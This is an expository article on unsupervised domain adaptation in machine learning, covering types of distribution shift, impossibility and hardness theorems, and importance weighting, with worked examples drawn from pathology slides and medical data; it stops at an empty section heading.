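# Domain adaptation under distribution shift: when invariant conditionals and aligned representations help, and when they mislead predictions

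## The problem of learning from one distribution and predicting on another

In machine learning and statistics, domain adaptation means fitting a model to data from one probability distribution and using it to predict on data from another. Standard learning theory assumes that the two distributions are the same, so a model's error on held-out data from the training distribution is a fair estimate of its error in use. When the distributions differ, that estimate can be badly wrong. Labeling data from the new distribution and retraining is the obvious remedy, but it is often too slow or too expensive.

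Camelyon17, a well-studied example from pathology, is a collection of 1,000 digitally scanned slides of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. Pathologists outlined the tumors on only 50 of them. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cut those 50 slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The task is to predict whether the central square of a patch contains any tumor. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from another. Half of the patches in each set contain tumor, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Koh and colleagues found that a model with standard training did substantially worse on the shifted test data than on data like its training set, both on this dataset and on the nine others in the benchmark. They also cite earlier work on similar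 slides that attributes most of the variation between hospitals to staining, the dyeing that makes cells visible under a microscope.

Suppose a new hospital has provided scans but no diagnoses. This is realistic, since 950 of the Camelyon17 slides have no tumor outlines. The scans still show what the new hospital's images look like. Unsupervised domain adaptation is the attempt to learn a predictor for the new hospital from these unlabeled scans and labeled data from elsewhere.

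### Domains, risk and the baseline

The covariates $X$ are the model's inputs (here, the pixel values of a patch), and the response $Y$ is the quantity to predict. A response that is a class, such as tumor or no tumor, is also called a label. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$. The source domain supplies labeled training data, and the target domain is where someone needs predictions. There may be several sources, as with the three training hospitals.

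The risk of a predictor $h$ is its expected error in a given domain. For classification, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, use the probability of a wrong label, so that the target risk is

$$R_t(h) = P_t\big(h(X) \neq Y\big)$$

and the source risk $R_s(h)$ is the same expression under the source distribution. A source-only model is one that minimizes average error on the source cases and ignores the target (machine learning papers usually call the procedure empirical risk minimization, or ERM). It is the natural baseline, because an adapted model is worth the trouble only if its target risk is lower. The difficulty is that $R_t$ depends on target labels. Held-out source patches can pin down $R_s$ very precisely and still leave $R_t$ wide open.

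### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

We can generate a data point by drawing covariates and then a response given those covariates, or by drawing a class and then covariates typical of that class. Both methods give the same joint distribution, so neither is more correct, but each suggests a different part of the distribution to hold fixed while the rest changes.

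Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. For example, a model that predicts taxi fares from trip length may be trained on trips in the city center and then used at the airport, where trips are longer but the tariff is the same. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, as when the city raises the tariff and the same trip costs more.

Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. Flu is an easy case: it is commoner in winter, though a person who has it coughs about as much in either season. Suppose that 80 percent of people with flu have a cough, and 20 percent of people without it. If 5 percent of a clinic's patients have flu in summer, then by Bayes' rule

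$$P(\text{flu}\mid\text{cough}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.17$$

With 30 percent in winter, the same calculation gives about 0.63. So label shift usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$ too, which formally makes it a case of concept shift. It is a manageable case, because Bayes' rule gives the new $P(Y\mid X)$ once the new class proportions are known. Covariate shift and label shift therefore cannot both describe the same data, except in special cases, such as when the covariates determine the class with certainty.

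Choosing between the descriptions takes knowledge from outside the data. Kouw and Loog use a small heart disease dataset with age and cholesterol as covariates, where the source is patients from Budapest and the target is patients from Long Beach, California. The two groups visibly differ in age, and a linear classifier trained on the Budapest patients fits the Long Beach patients poorly. If patients of the same age and cholesterol level have the same chance of heart disease in both cities, this is covariate shift. If the cities differ in smoking or treatment, it probably isn't. A plot of the Long Beach patients without their diagnoses would look the same in both cases.

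Several types of shift can occur together in real hospitals. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a model trained on brain tumor scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner, mostly of older patients, but meant for clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Image quality changes, and so do the size and appearance of the brains and the frequency of each tumor type. If a clinic's radiologists also use a different grading scale, there is concept shift too, because the same scan would get a different label.

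There is some disagreement about how to classify scanner differences. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners and acquisition protocols among the common sources of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues put them in a separate class, "acquisition shift", because they alter how an image records the anatomy. The separate class seems safer because these differences can also change $P(Y\mid X)$. If one laboratory stains its slides darker than another, a shade of purple that indicated tumor in the first may indicate ordinary tissue in the second, even with the same patients and pathologists.

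Here "conditional shift" means a change in $P(X\mid Y)$, the distribution of the covariates given the class, as Castro and colleagues use the term. This happens, for instance, when a disease presents differently in another population. Some authors instead use the term for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, as a synonym for concept shift.

### What data the target supplies

Unsupervised adaptation is closely related to several other problems, but results for one often don't carry over to another. In domain generalization, no target data is available during training, and the aim is a model that will work in hospitals nobody has sampled yet. The official Camelyon17 task in *WILDS* is a domain generalization problem. Using unannotated slides from the test hospital during training would make it unsupervised adaptation.

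In supervised adaptation, the target supplies a few labels. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study the typical form, with a large labeled source sample and a small labeled target sample, in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Terminology varies, and Kouw and Loog call any setting with at least one target label "semi-supervised domain adaptation". The target labels make it possible to train a model on the target sample alone, so an adapted model has to outperform that model as well. In test-time adaptation, the model is deployed first and its parameters change as unlabeled cases arrive, often after the source data have become unavailable.

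### Representations

Many adaptation methods operate on a representation, a function $\phi(X)$ of the covariates. For example, a color patch of 96 by 96 pixels consists of 27,648 numbers. A neural network converts these, layer by layer, into a much shorter list $\phi(x)$, and a simple final predictor $g$ converts that list into a class. The whole model is $h(x) = g(\phi(x))$.

The choice of $\phi$ determines which differences between cases remain. Converting every patch to grayscale, a crude, hand-made representation, would remove the hue of the stain along with any diagnostic information in it. A representation that outputs the same number for every patch has the same distribution in every hospital but is useless, so a method must aim for more than sameness across domains.

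### Structural causal models

The factorizations describe the outcome of a shift. To reason about where a shift comes from, researchers borrow the structural causal model from causal inference. It is a list of equations, one per variable, and each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes plus a noise term:

$$V_i = f_i(\text{direct causes of } V_i,\; U_i)$$

Running the equations once in causal order produces one case, and running them many times produces a distribution. Two domains share most of their equations, and a shift is a change in the others, either in the function $f_i$ or in the distribution of the noise $U_i$. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) describes the domains as a single system under different interventions.

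A model with three variables is enough to see the use of this. Let $X_1$ be a patient's past exposure to some hazard, $Y$ the severity of a disease that the hazard causes, and $X_2$ a laboratory reading that depends on the severity:

$$X_1 = U_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + U_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + a + U_2$$

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant $a$ is the laboratory's calibration error, which is 0 in the source and positive in the target, so only the third equation differs between the domains. The best predictor in the source is the average $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, with a mean squared error of 1/2. In the target, its predictions are too high by $a/2$ on average, and its mean squared error rises to $1/2 + a^2/4$. A predictor that uses $X_1$ alone has a mean squared error of 1 in both domains.

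So the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ stays the same under the shift, but the distribution of $Y$ given both covariates changes. The predictor that uses the miscalibrated reading is still more accurate until $a$ passes $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4, so whether to prefer the stable predictor depends on the size of the shift. Kostin and colleagues give skin cancer as a clinical example. The causes of the disease are safe covariates, one symptom looks different in a population with another skin tone, and it is uncertain whether a second symptom has shifted too.

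### Predicting effects and predicting causes

In the small model above, one covariate is a cause of the response and the other is an effect. Cases where the covariates are all causes or all effects are easier to reason about, and Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) gave the standard account of them in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. Prediction is causal when the covariates cause the response and anticausal when the response causes the covariates. Their example of anticausal prediction is handwriting recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces an image from which a classifier has to recover that intention. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that machine learning classifiers more often seemed to be solving anticausal problems.

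Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism from cause to effect is independent of the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Gene splicing is a plausible example, since its basic machinery may be much the same across species whose genomes differ. If the covariates are the causes, the mechanism is $P(Y\mid X)$, which should stay the same when $P(X)$ changes, as in covariate shift. If the response is the cause, the mechanism is $P(X\mid Y)$, which should stay the same when $P(Y)$ changes, as in label shift. This is a sensible default, but a shift can always change the mechanism itself, as in the laboratory with the calibration error. They also warn that a fitted model may not be safe to reuse as it stands even if $P(Y\mid X)$ is unchanged, because with finite data it may be accurate only where the source had plenty of cases.

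To find the causal direction between a medical image and its label, Castro and colleagues ask whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting the result from the photograph is anticausal. The edit might well change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" on the same photograph, so predicting that verdict is causal. By this test, predicting the Camelyon17 labels is causal, because pathologists drew the outlines by looking at the slides. If one treats the outlines as a stand-in for the actual tumor, the direction reverses. Both readings are reasonable, and the choice affects which kind of shift one should expect.

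Many problems have both covariates that cause the response and covariates that are effects of it. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, treat this mixed case separately because methods that work for purely anticausal problems can fail on it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) adds that even assuming covariate shift involves a causal assumption here. The change of domain must not directly affect the covariates that are effects of the response, and we cannot confirm this without target labels.

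### Four assumptions

Some assumption linking source and target is unavoidable. Chen and Bühlmann call the problem ill-posed without one, and Wu and colleagues point out that for any algorithm and any source data there is some target on which the result will be poor. Most of the methods rest on one of four:

1. The response given all the covariates is the same, $P_s(Y\mid X) = P_t(Y\mid X)$. This is covariate shift, and the classic method gives more weight to source cases that resemble the target.
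2. The response given some of the covariates is the same, as with $X_1$ in the small model. The work lies in finding out which covariates those are.
3. The covariates have the same distribution after a transformation, $P_s(\phi(X)) = P_t(\phi(X))$. Unlabeled data are enough to check this one directly, but it leaves the response out altogether.
4. The covariates given the class are the same, $P_s(X\mid Y) = P_t(X\mid Y)$. This is label shift. A weaker version asks it only of certain features $\phi(X)$, which Wu and colleagues call conditionally invariant components.

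## Why unlabeled target data cannot confirm the assumption

Three of these four assumptions concern how covariates and responses are related in the target, but an unlabeled sample contains only the covariates. An example with a single binary covariate shows how much such a sample leaves undetermined.

### Two worlds with the same data

Let $X$ be 1 for a dark tissue patch and 0 for a pale one, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patch contains tumor. In the source, half of the patches are dark, and

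$$P_s(Y=1\mid X=1) = 0.9, \qquad P_s(Y=1\mid X=0) = 0.1$$

The best source-only model is "predict $Y=X$", which is wrong 10 percent of the time. In the target, 70 percent of the patches are dark, and none of the patches have labels. In world A, the target has the same conditional probabilities as the source, so covariate shift holds. In world B, the two probabilities are swapped, so 10 percent of dark patches and 90 percent of pale ones contain tumor.

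The labeled source data look the same in both worlds, and so do the unlabeled target patches. A million more scans would only pin down the 70 percent more precisely. Yet the error of "predict $Y=X$" is

$$R_A = 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.1, \qquad R_B = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.9$$

A cleverer rule doesn't help. At each value $x$, the probability of tumor in world B is 1 minus its probability in world A. So whatever a rule $h$ predicts at $x$, its chances of being wrong there in the two worlds add up to 1, and averaging over the target patches gives

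$$R_A(h) + R_B(h) = \sum_x P_t(x)\,\big[P_A(Y\neq h(x)\mid x) + P_B(Y\neq h(x)\mid x)\big] = 1$$

| Rule | Error in world A | Error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Predict $Y=X$ | 10% | 90% |
| Predict $Y=1-X$ | 90% | 10% |
| Always predict tumor | 34% | 66% |
| Never predict tumor | 66% | 34% |

An adaptation algorithm receives the same data in worlds A and B, so it produces the same rule in both or, if it is randomized, draws its rule from the same distribution. Its expected error is 50 percent or more in at least one of them. A single target label would help distinguish the worlds, since a dark patch with tumor is nine times as probable in A as in B.

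World B is a drastic change, and smaller changes do less damage. If each conditional probability in the target is within 0.05 of its source value, "predict $Y=X$" is wrong between 5 and 15 percent of the time. But the 0.05 bound is an assumption about target labels, so it has to come from knowledge of the stain, the disease or the labeling practice.

### The impossibility theorems

World B violates covariate shift, but adaptation can fail even when covariate shift holds. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They studied covariate shift together with two other common assumptions: that the covariate distributions are similar and that some single rule has low error in both domains.

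Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the formal statements. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of rules from which the learner chooses. The usual measure of dissimilarity here is the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ divergence,

$$d = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big|P_s(h(X)\neq h'(X)) - P_t(h(X)\neq h'(X))\big|$$

which is small if every pair of rules disagrees about equally often in source and target. It involves no labels, so one can estimate it from unlabeled data. The joint error is the lowest total error that one rule can achieve in the two domains, $\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} [R_s(h) + R_t(h)]$. If both quantities are small, a good source rule is also a good target rule, because

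$$R_t(h) \le R_s(h) + d + \lambda$$

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the four rules in the table. For "predict $Y=X$", the source error is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.2 in both worlds, but $\lambda$ is 0.2 in world A and 0.84 in world B. The bound is therefore 50 percent in A, which is loose but still a guarantee, and above 100 percent in B, where it is worthless. Of the three terms, only $\lambda$ differs between the worlds, and computing it requires target labels.

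Assuming covariate shift does not replace the assumption that $\lambda$ is small. Suppose the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way, is much smaller than the number of possible covariate values. Then there are source and target covariate distributions with arbitrarily small divergence on which every learner can fail, whatever the sample sizes. For each learner, some labeling satisfies covariate shift but gives that learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

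The survey illustrates this with alternating points on a line. The source cases are at 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99, all in class 0, and the target cases are at 0, 0.02, ..., 0.98, all in class 1. Each available rule predicts class 1 below some threshold $t$ and class 0 elsewhere. Any interval contains nearly the same share of the source as of the target, so the divergence is only 0.02. Covariate shift also holds, but trivially, because no covariate value occurs in both domains. The rule that fits the source perfectly, "always 0", is wrong on every target case. If the target cases had been in class 0, the learner would have seen the same data, and the same rule would have been right on all of them.

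Covariate shift also cannot replace the assumption of a small divergence. This theorem requires only that, within some region, the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ mark out more than two nested sets as class 1, as thresholds do. Suppose every source case lies at 0 and has class 1, while every target case lies at 0.5. Rules that assign class 1 below 0.3 and below 0.7 both fit the source, but they disagree about every target case. Covariate shift holds and $\lambda$ is zero whichever rule is right, so a learner without target labels has to guess between them.

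The covariate shift assumption does not help in either example because it constrains the target only at covariate values that also occur in the source. Redko and colleagues add that the assumption is redundant when $d$ and $\lambda$ are both small, since the bound then holds without it.

Ben-David and colleagues also showed that giving more weight to source cases that resemble the target can greatly improve predictions in one problem and ruin them in another that looks identical to the learner. Suppose the source covariate is uniform between 0 and 1, with class 1 below 0.7, class 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and class 1 again above 0.9. The target covariate is uniform between 0.9 and 1. Among rules that predict class 1 below a threshold and class 0 above it, the best for the source has its threshold at 0.7. If covariate shift holds, every target case is in class 1, so this rule is always wrong on the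 target, while reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and gets every target case right. If the target cases are in class 0 instead, the unadapted rule is always right on the target and the reweighted one is always wrong. Yet the joint error is smaller in this second problem, where reweighting fails (0.1, against 0.2).

### How much data would be enough

If covariate shift holds and the source covers every covariate value that occurs in the target, unlimited data solve the problem, because the source labels reveal $P(Y\mid X)$ at all of those values. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) studied how much data this requires and found discouraging results.

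Their assumptions are generous. Labels are a fixed function of the covariates, the same in both domains. Every covariate value is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. The learner chooses between only two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is perfect on the target. The divergence is zero, and a single target label would settle the matter. Even so, suppose we want an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon+\delta$ is below 1/2. No algorithm can achieve this on all such problems if the source and target samples, of sizes $m$ and $n$, satisfy

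$$m + n < \sqrt{\big(1 - 2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible covariate values. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, that number is $2^{100}$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the two samples together would need about 870 trillion images.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that half of all possible images are in class 1, with no pattern to which half, and that the source draws uniformly from all images. The target draws uniformly from either the class 1 images or the class 0 images. The learner can tell which only if the same image appears in both the labeled source sample and the unlabeled target sample. As in the birthday problem, a match becomes likely once each sample contains roughly the square root of the total number of images.

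Real images do have patterns, and similar images usually belong to the same class. Ben-David and Urner also covered this situation. If cases of different classes are always at least $1/L$ apart, and there are $D$ covariates with values between 0 and 1, the lower bound becomes $\sqrt{(L+1)^D(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))}$, so each additional covariate multiplies it by $\sqrt{L+1}$.

They also have a positive result. Suppose that a clear margin separates the classes in the target, that some available rule respects this margin, and that the source gives adequate coverage. The learner divides the covariate space into boxes small enough that no box contains target cases of more than one class. It discards source cases from boxes without target cases, then fits a rule to the rest. The labeled source sample can then be of ordinary size, and only the unlabeled sample, which is usually much cheaper to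 collect, has to be large. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) had concluded that even without shift, unlabeled data cannot improve worst-case sample-size guarantees unless one makes strong assumptions. Here those assumptions are covariate shift, coverage and the margin, and the unlabeled sample helps only if they hold.

### Are the bad cases rare?

These theorems concern the worst case. Every learner fails on some labeling, but such labelings may hardly ever occur in pathology or anywhere else. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) raise this objection to worst-case analysis in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* and use an average instead.

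In this setup, a problem consists of a source covariate distribution, a target covariate distribution and one labeling rule that applies to both. The problem is drawn at random from a probability distribution $\pi$. The learner knows $\pi$ but not which problem was drawn. Given the labeled source sample and the unlabeled target sample, it can use Bayes' rule to compute $\rho(y\mid x)$, the probability that a target case with covariates $x$ has class $y$. The optimal learner predicts the most probable class at each $x$.

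Dong and colleagues measure the difficulty of the problem by the uncertainty that remains, which they call posterior target label uncertainty:

$$U = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}\big[H(\rho(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 0 if the class is certain and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 1 bit if they are equally probable. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts $U$ into a lower bound on error. With two classes, anyone who knows the prediction and whether it was wrong can work out the label. The prediction itself adds no information about the label, since the learner made it from data that $\rho$ already takes into account. So the uncertainty about the label cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether the prediction was wrong. If the learner's expected error is $e$, this means

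$$U \le -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \le 2\sqrt{e(1-e)}$$

Squaring and rearranging gives $e \ge U^2/4 + e^2$. No learner has an error below the optimal error $e^*$, so $e \ge U^2/4 + (e^*)^2$. For $k > 2$ classes, the corresponding bound is $e \ge (U-1)/\log_2(k-1)$.

One of their examples uses points on a circle. A straight line through the center separates the two classes, and every angle of the line is equally likely. The source cases lie on the lower right quarter of the circle. Suppose they are all in class 1, so the line doesn't cross that quarter. If the target is the upper left quarter, directly opposite, every target case must be in class 0. Then $U$ is zero and the optimal learner makes no mistakes. If the target is the upper right quarter, the line crosses it at an unknown point. The learner's best guess is the middle, which gives an expected error of 25 percent. Here $U$ is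 about 0.72 bits, and the bound gives an error of at least 19 percent. The opposite quarter is farther from the source than the adjacent one, so a measure of plain distance between the distributions would wrongly rank it as the harder target.

In another of their examples, the unlabeled target cases even reveal the labeling rule. The target is a vertical line segment at an unknown height, and $\pi$ contains only problems in which the class boundary passes through its midpoint. The learner finds the midpoint from the unlabeled cases, and one source label (from anywhere but the boundary) shows which class lies on which side. The optimal error is zero, although the standard divergence is at its maximum. But this works only because every problem in $\pi$ places the boundary at the middle of the target cases.

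All of this requires a known $\pi$, which the authors acknowledge practitioners often cannot specify precisely. They suggest that specifying $\pi$ may be possible when related graphical models describe the two domains. They also replace the average over the target distribution with an average over the target sample, so that $U$ can be estimated from data, but the calculation still requires $\pi$.

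Every problem in their setup has one labeling rule for both domains, so covariate shift holds by assumption and world B cannot occur. If we extend the approach by giving world A a prior probability $a$, the data are equally probable in both worlds, so by Bayes' rule the probability of world A stays at $a$ however large the sample. The expected error of "predict $Y=X$" is $0.9 - 0.8a$, which is 14 percent if $a$ is 0.95 and 50 percent if $a$ is 0.5. The average-case reply is a good answer to the objection that the theorems dwell on rare cases, but it provides no evidence that a particular hospital is not one of them.

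### What unlabeled data can and cannot reveal

Unlabeled data can reveal a change in $P(X)$. In the example, a few hundred patches from each domain would be enough to distinguish 70 percent dark from 50 percent. Detecting such a change can help the learner choose a rule. Redko and colleagues describe a problem with three points in a row, where the outer two are in class 1 and the middle one is in class 0. No linear rule gets all three right. If the target contains only the middle point and one of the outer ones, a linear rule can be perfect, but the learner needs target covariates to know which outer point the target contains, however much source data it has.

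A lack of overlap is also visible in principle, because target cases appear where the source has none. This is easy to check with few covariates, but with many, almost every new case falls in a region where the source sample has no cases. Redko and colleagues conclude from the hardness results that useful estimates of the ratio between the two distributions can require prohibitively large samples.

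Unlabeled data can reveal a change in class proportions only if $P(X\mid Y)$ is fixed. In the source, 90 percent of tumor patches and 10 percent of the others are dark. If those rates still hold in the target, where 70 percent of patches are dark, then 75 percent of target patches contain tumor. This label shift is a third possible world that fits the same data as A and B, in which 66 and 34 percent of target patches contain tumor.

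Unlabeled target data can refute the label shift assumption in some cases. If 95 percent of the target patches were dark, no mixture of the two classes could produce that proportion, and we would have to reject the assumption. But unlabeled data cannot refute covariate shift, because any target distribution of $X$ is compatible with an unchanged $P(Y\mid X)$.

Without a further assumption, unlabeled data cannot show whether $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed. A change in $P(X)$ may be a reason for suspicion, but either distribution can change without the other. In the taxi example, the trips may look exactly as they did before the tariff rose, even though every predicted fare is now too low. Methods that estimate target error from unlabeled cases need additional assumptions for the same reason.

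## When the response given all covariates stays the same

Source labels remain usable under covariate shift because the response given the covariates follows the same distribution in the source and the target. Only the proportions of covariate values differ. The standard remedy is to weight the source cases to match the target proportions.

### Importance weighting

The weight of a case is its density ratio, $w(x) = P_t(x)/P_s(x)$ (for continuous covariates, a ratio of densities). To see why this works, write out the target risk of a model $h$ and replace $P_t(x)$ with $P_s(x)\,w(x)$:

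$$R_t(h) = \sum_{x,y} P_t(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] = \sum_{x,y} P_s(x)\,w(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}[h(X)\neq Y]\big]$$

The last expression is an average over source cases, so we can estimate it from source labels. The derivation uses the covariate shift assumption by treating $P(y\mid x)$ as the same in both domains, which is why it has no subscript. The same steps work for squared error or any other loss. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced this correction, called importance weighting, in 2000.

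Suppose $X$ is 1 for a blurred scan and 0 for a sharp one. Blurred scans make up 20 percent of the source and 80 percent of the target, and a model errs on 5 percent of sharp scans and 30 percent of blurred ones. Its error is

$$R_s = 0.8\times 0.05 + 0.2\times 0.30 = 0.10, \qquad R_t = 0.2\times 0.05 + 0.8\times 0.30 = 0.25$$

The weights are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ for sharp scans and $0.8/0.2 = 4$ for blurred ones. Weighting the source errors gives the target error without using any target labels, $0.8\times 0.25\times 0.05 + 0.2\times 4\times 0.30 = 0.25$.

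In practice the density ratio is unknown. A common way to estimate it is to pool equal numbers of unlabeled source and target cases and train a classifier to tell them apart. In such a pool, 80 percent of the blurred scans come from the target, so the odds that a blurred scan is a target case are 4 to 1, which equals its weight of 4. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) proves that logistic regression can serve as this classifier when both covariate distributions belong to the same exponential family, a broad group that includes the normal and gamma distributions. The sample size that guarantees an estimate of a target average to within $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample by 256. This is an upper bound, and real problems may need far less data.

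### When weighting changes the fitted model

Training can also use the weights by minimizing the weighted average error instead of the plain average. Whether this changes much depends on what the model can fit.

Suppose a car's braking distance is the square of its speed, in units where the top speed is 1. The source contains test drives at speeds spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the target contains only speeds from 0.5 to 1. The density ratio is 2 above 0.5 and 0 below it. If the model has to be a straight line, the best one for the source is $x - 1/6$, and its mean squared error on the target is 1/180. Weighting the fit by the density ratio excludes the slower drives and produces a steeper line, about $1.5x - 0.54$, whose error on the target is 1/2880, or 16 times smaller.

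If the model includes a squared term, it can fit the true curve everywhere, so weighted and unweighted training both arrive at $x^2$. With noisy measurements, weighted training would be worse, because it discards the slower half of the drives, which also help to estimate the curve.

The straight line is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true relationship. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), Zhang, Xie and Zhang prove that when a linear model is correctly specified and the noise is equally large everywhere, ordinary least squares has the lowest expected target error of all the weighted fits they consider. They also prove that when the model is misspecified, only full weighting converges in general to the best linear model for the target.

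So weighting mainly helps models that are too simple. A large neural network with plenty of source data is closer to the squared-term case, so weighting may do little for it.

### The variance cost

Weighted averages are noisier than plain ones, since a few heavily weighted cases can dominate them. The usual summary of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

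which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. Of 1,000 source scans in the example, 800 have weight 0.25 and 200 have weight 4. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 3,250, so $n_{\text{eff}} = 1{,}000^2/3{,}250 \approx 308$. The estimate of 25 percent has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points (if we divide by the sum of the weights). With 1,000 labeled target scans it would be 1.4.

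The loss grows quickly with the size of the shift. In large samples $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about $n/\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)^2]$. For a normally distributed covariate whose mean moves by $\Delta$ standard deviations, the denominator is $e^{\Delta^2}$, so 1,000 source cases count as 368 after a shift of one standard deviation and as 18 after a shift of two. The loss also compounds across covariates. With ten independent covariates that each shift as blur does in the example, the denominator is $3.25^{10}$, and a million source cases count as about eight.

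One response is to temper the weights by raising them to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the scan example, this gives:

| Exponent $\lambda$ | Weight of a sharp scan | Weight of a blurred scan | Estimated target error | Effective size of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 17.5% | 640 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 0.25 | 4 | 25% | 308 |

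Tempering makes estimates more precise but adds bias. The best exponent depends on the noise, the severity of the shift and how badly the model is misspecified, none of which the analyst knows exactly.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang therefore fit a linear model at each of several exponents from 0 to 1 and average the results instead of choosing one. They set the averaging weights using a formula that estimates target error from only source labels and unlabeled target covariates. If the model is misspecified, the average does as well in the limit as the best possible mixture of the candidate fits. If the model is correctly specified, a version with a penalty that grows with the sample size moves nearly all the weight to fits with little or no correction. The proofs assume covariate shift, a bounded density ratio, and ratio estimates whose errors become negligible.

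They tested the method on U.S. birth records, predicting the weight of babies born in 2024 from 50 to 200 labeled births in 2016, with covariates such as the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. At every sample size, the averaged model came closest on average, over 1,000 repetitions, to whichever method was best in each repetition, and full weighting did worse than no weighting. But the differences were small. With 200 births, the average gap to the best method was 0.0005 squared kilograms for the averaged model, 0.0009 for the unweighted one and 0.0010 for the fully weighted one. This is decent evidence that full weighting is a poor default in small samples, and weaker evidence that averaging is worth the extra effort.

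### Density ratios without an upper limit

If the density ratio never exceeds some number $B$, an unadapted model has a simple guarantee:

$$R_t(h) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}[h(X)\neq Y]\big] \le B\,R_s(h)$$

In the scan example, $B$ is 4, so a source error of 10 percent implies a target error of at most 40 percent. The same inequality holds for the squared distance between a fitted curve and the true one. A method that learns the true curve in the source therefore also learns it in the target, at the same rate apart from the factor $B$.

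But many density ratios have no upper limit. When the mean of a normal distribution shifts, for example, the ratio keeps growing toward one side. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, asked when an unweighted model still predicts well on the target. They found that this depends on how often very large ratios occur in the source. If the probability of exceeding a given ratio falls at least exponentially as that ratio grows, the target error is at most the source error times a factor of order $\log N$, plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of labeled source cases. Some shifts between gamma distributions meet this condition. The shifted normal distribution does not, and its factor grows faster than any power of $\log N$ but more slowly than any positive power of $N$.

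Xu and colleagues simulated a problem with five covariates and a shift between gamma distributions. They compared a neural network with no weights, one with weights estimated from the data, and one weighted by the true density ratio. With 500 labeled source cases and little noise, the mean squared errors on the target were 0.62, 2.08 and 0.82, respectively. With 3,000 cases they were 0.12, 0.33 and 0.19. The unweighted network had the lowest error at all three noise levels and all six sample sizes, as one would expect if weighting adds variance to a flexible model and brings little benefit. They caution that this isn't a general rule, because for some restricted kernel methods (which fit smooth curves from a limited family) the unweighted estimator is known to converge more slowly on the target.

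For problems where weighting is needed, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give a way to estimate a ratio without an upper limit. They first compare the target with a mixture of source and target:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{P_t(x)}{(1-\alpha)P_s(x) + \alpha P_t(x)} = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x) + 1 - \alpha}$$

This relative ratio can't exceed $1/\alpha$, however large $w(x)$ becomes, which makes it easier to estimate. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the scan weights of 0.25 and 4 become 0.4 and 1.6. The method estimates $\phi$, cuts off values too close to the limit, and converts the result back into ordinary weights. It achieves near-optimal convergence rates for regression with kernel methods if $w(x)$ has a finite moment of order higher than two and the unlabeled sample sizes grow as a suitable power of the labeled sample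 size.

### Target cases with no source counterpart

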